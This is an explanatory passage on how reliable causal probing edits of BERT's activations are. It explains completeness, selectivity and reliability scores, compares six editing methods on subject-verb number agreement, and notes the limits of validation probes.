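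### Checking the edit itself

In causal probing, researchers use a probe for a property to decide how to edit a model's activations, then observe the output. If the edit fails to change the property, or also changes other properties, researchers can learn little about the property from the result. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measured both kinds of failure in BERT.

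The model had to fill the gap in sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the correct verb is "locks". The edits were meant to affect the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", but not that of the nearby noun, "keys". The researchers measured both properties before and after the edits, using validation probes that played no part in making them. They trained these probes on sentences in which the two properties were independent, so that neither probe could rely on the other property.

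Completeness measures how fully the edit changed the target. If an edit is meant to make the subject plural and the validation probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, the completeness is 0.9. An edit meant to erase grammatical number should leave the probe giving "singular" and "plural" a probability of 0.5 each. If the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.9, the completeness is 0.2.

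Selectivity measures how little the edit changed the other property. It is 1 if the probe's prediction for "keys" stays the same and 0 if it changes as much as possible. If the probability of "plural" falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the largest possible change was 0.8, so the selectivity is $1 - 0.2/0.8 = 0.75$. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either one is low. An edit that does nothing has a selectivity of 1 but a completeness close to 0, so its reliability is also close to 0.

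The table shows the results in BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength.

| Method | What the edit does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switches the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches the value, non-linear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Switches the value, non-linear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Switches the value, non-linear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
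| INLP | Erases the value, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases the value, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method was both fully complete and fully selective. Stronger edits changed the target more thoroughly, but past a certain strength they also damaged the other property. Non-linear edits were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was in layers 10 to 12.

Erasing edits had the lowest reliability in nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues point out that the subject of an English sentence is always singular or plural. An activation with number erased therefore corresponds to no real input, and the validation probes were not trained on anything like it. The classifiers used to make the edits are probably not the cause, because INLP and AlterRep used the same ones.

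If that explanation is right, some of the low completeness may come from errors in the probes rather than in the edits. The scoring also makes it harder for erasing edits to score well, because they have to land exactly where the probe is undecided, while an edit that pushes the activation much too far towards "plural" still scores close to 1.

A large effect on behaviour does not prove that an edit changed only what it was meant to change. Before the edits, BERT chose the right verb 98.6% of the time, and AlterRep lowered this to almost zero at most strengths. The non-linear methods could lower accuracy as much, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where they disturbed the nearby noun more. Some of the drop may therefore have been unrelated to whether the subject was singular or plural.

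*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the same scores to Pythia-70M and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Its method was more reliable than AlterRep, FGSM and PGD on most of the tests. But selectivity covers only the properties that researchers measure, so an edit with a perfect selectivity score could still change an unmeasured property, such as the verb's tense. The validation probes also show only what is decodable, and the network may read the property from a direction that the probes don't use.
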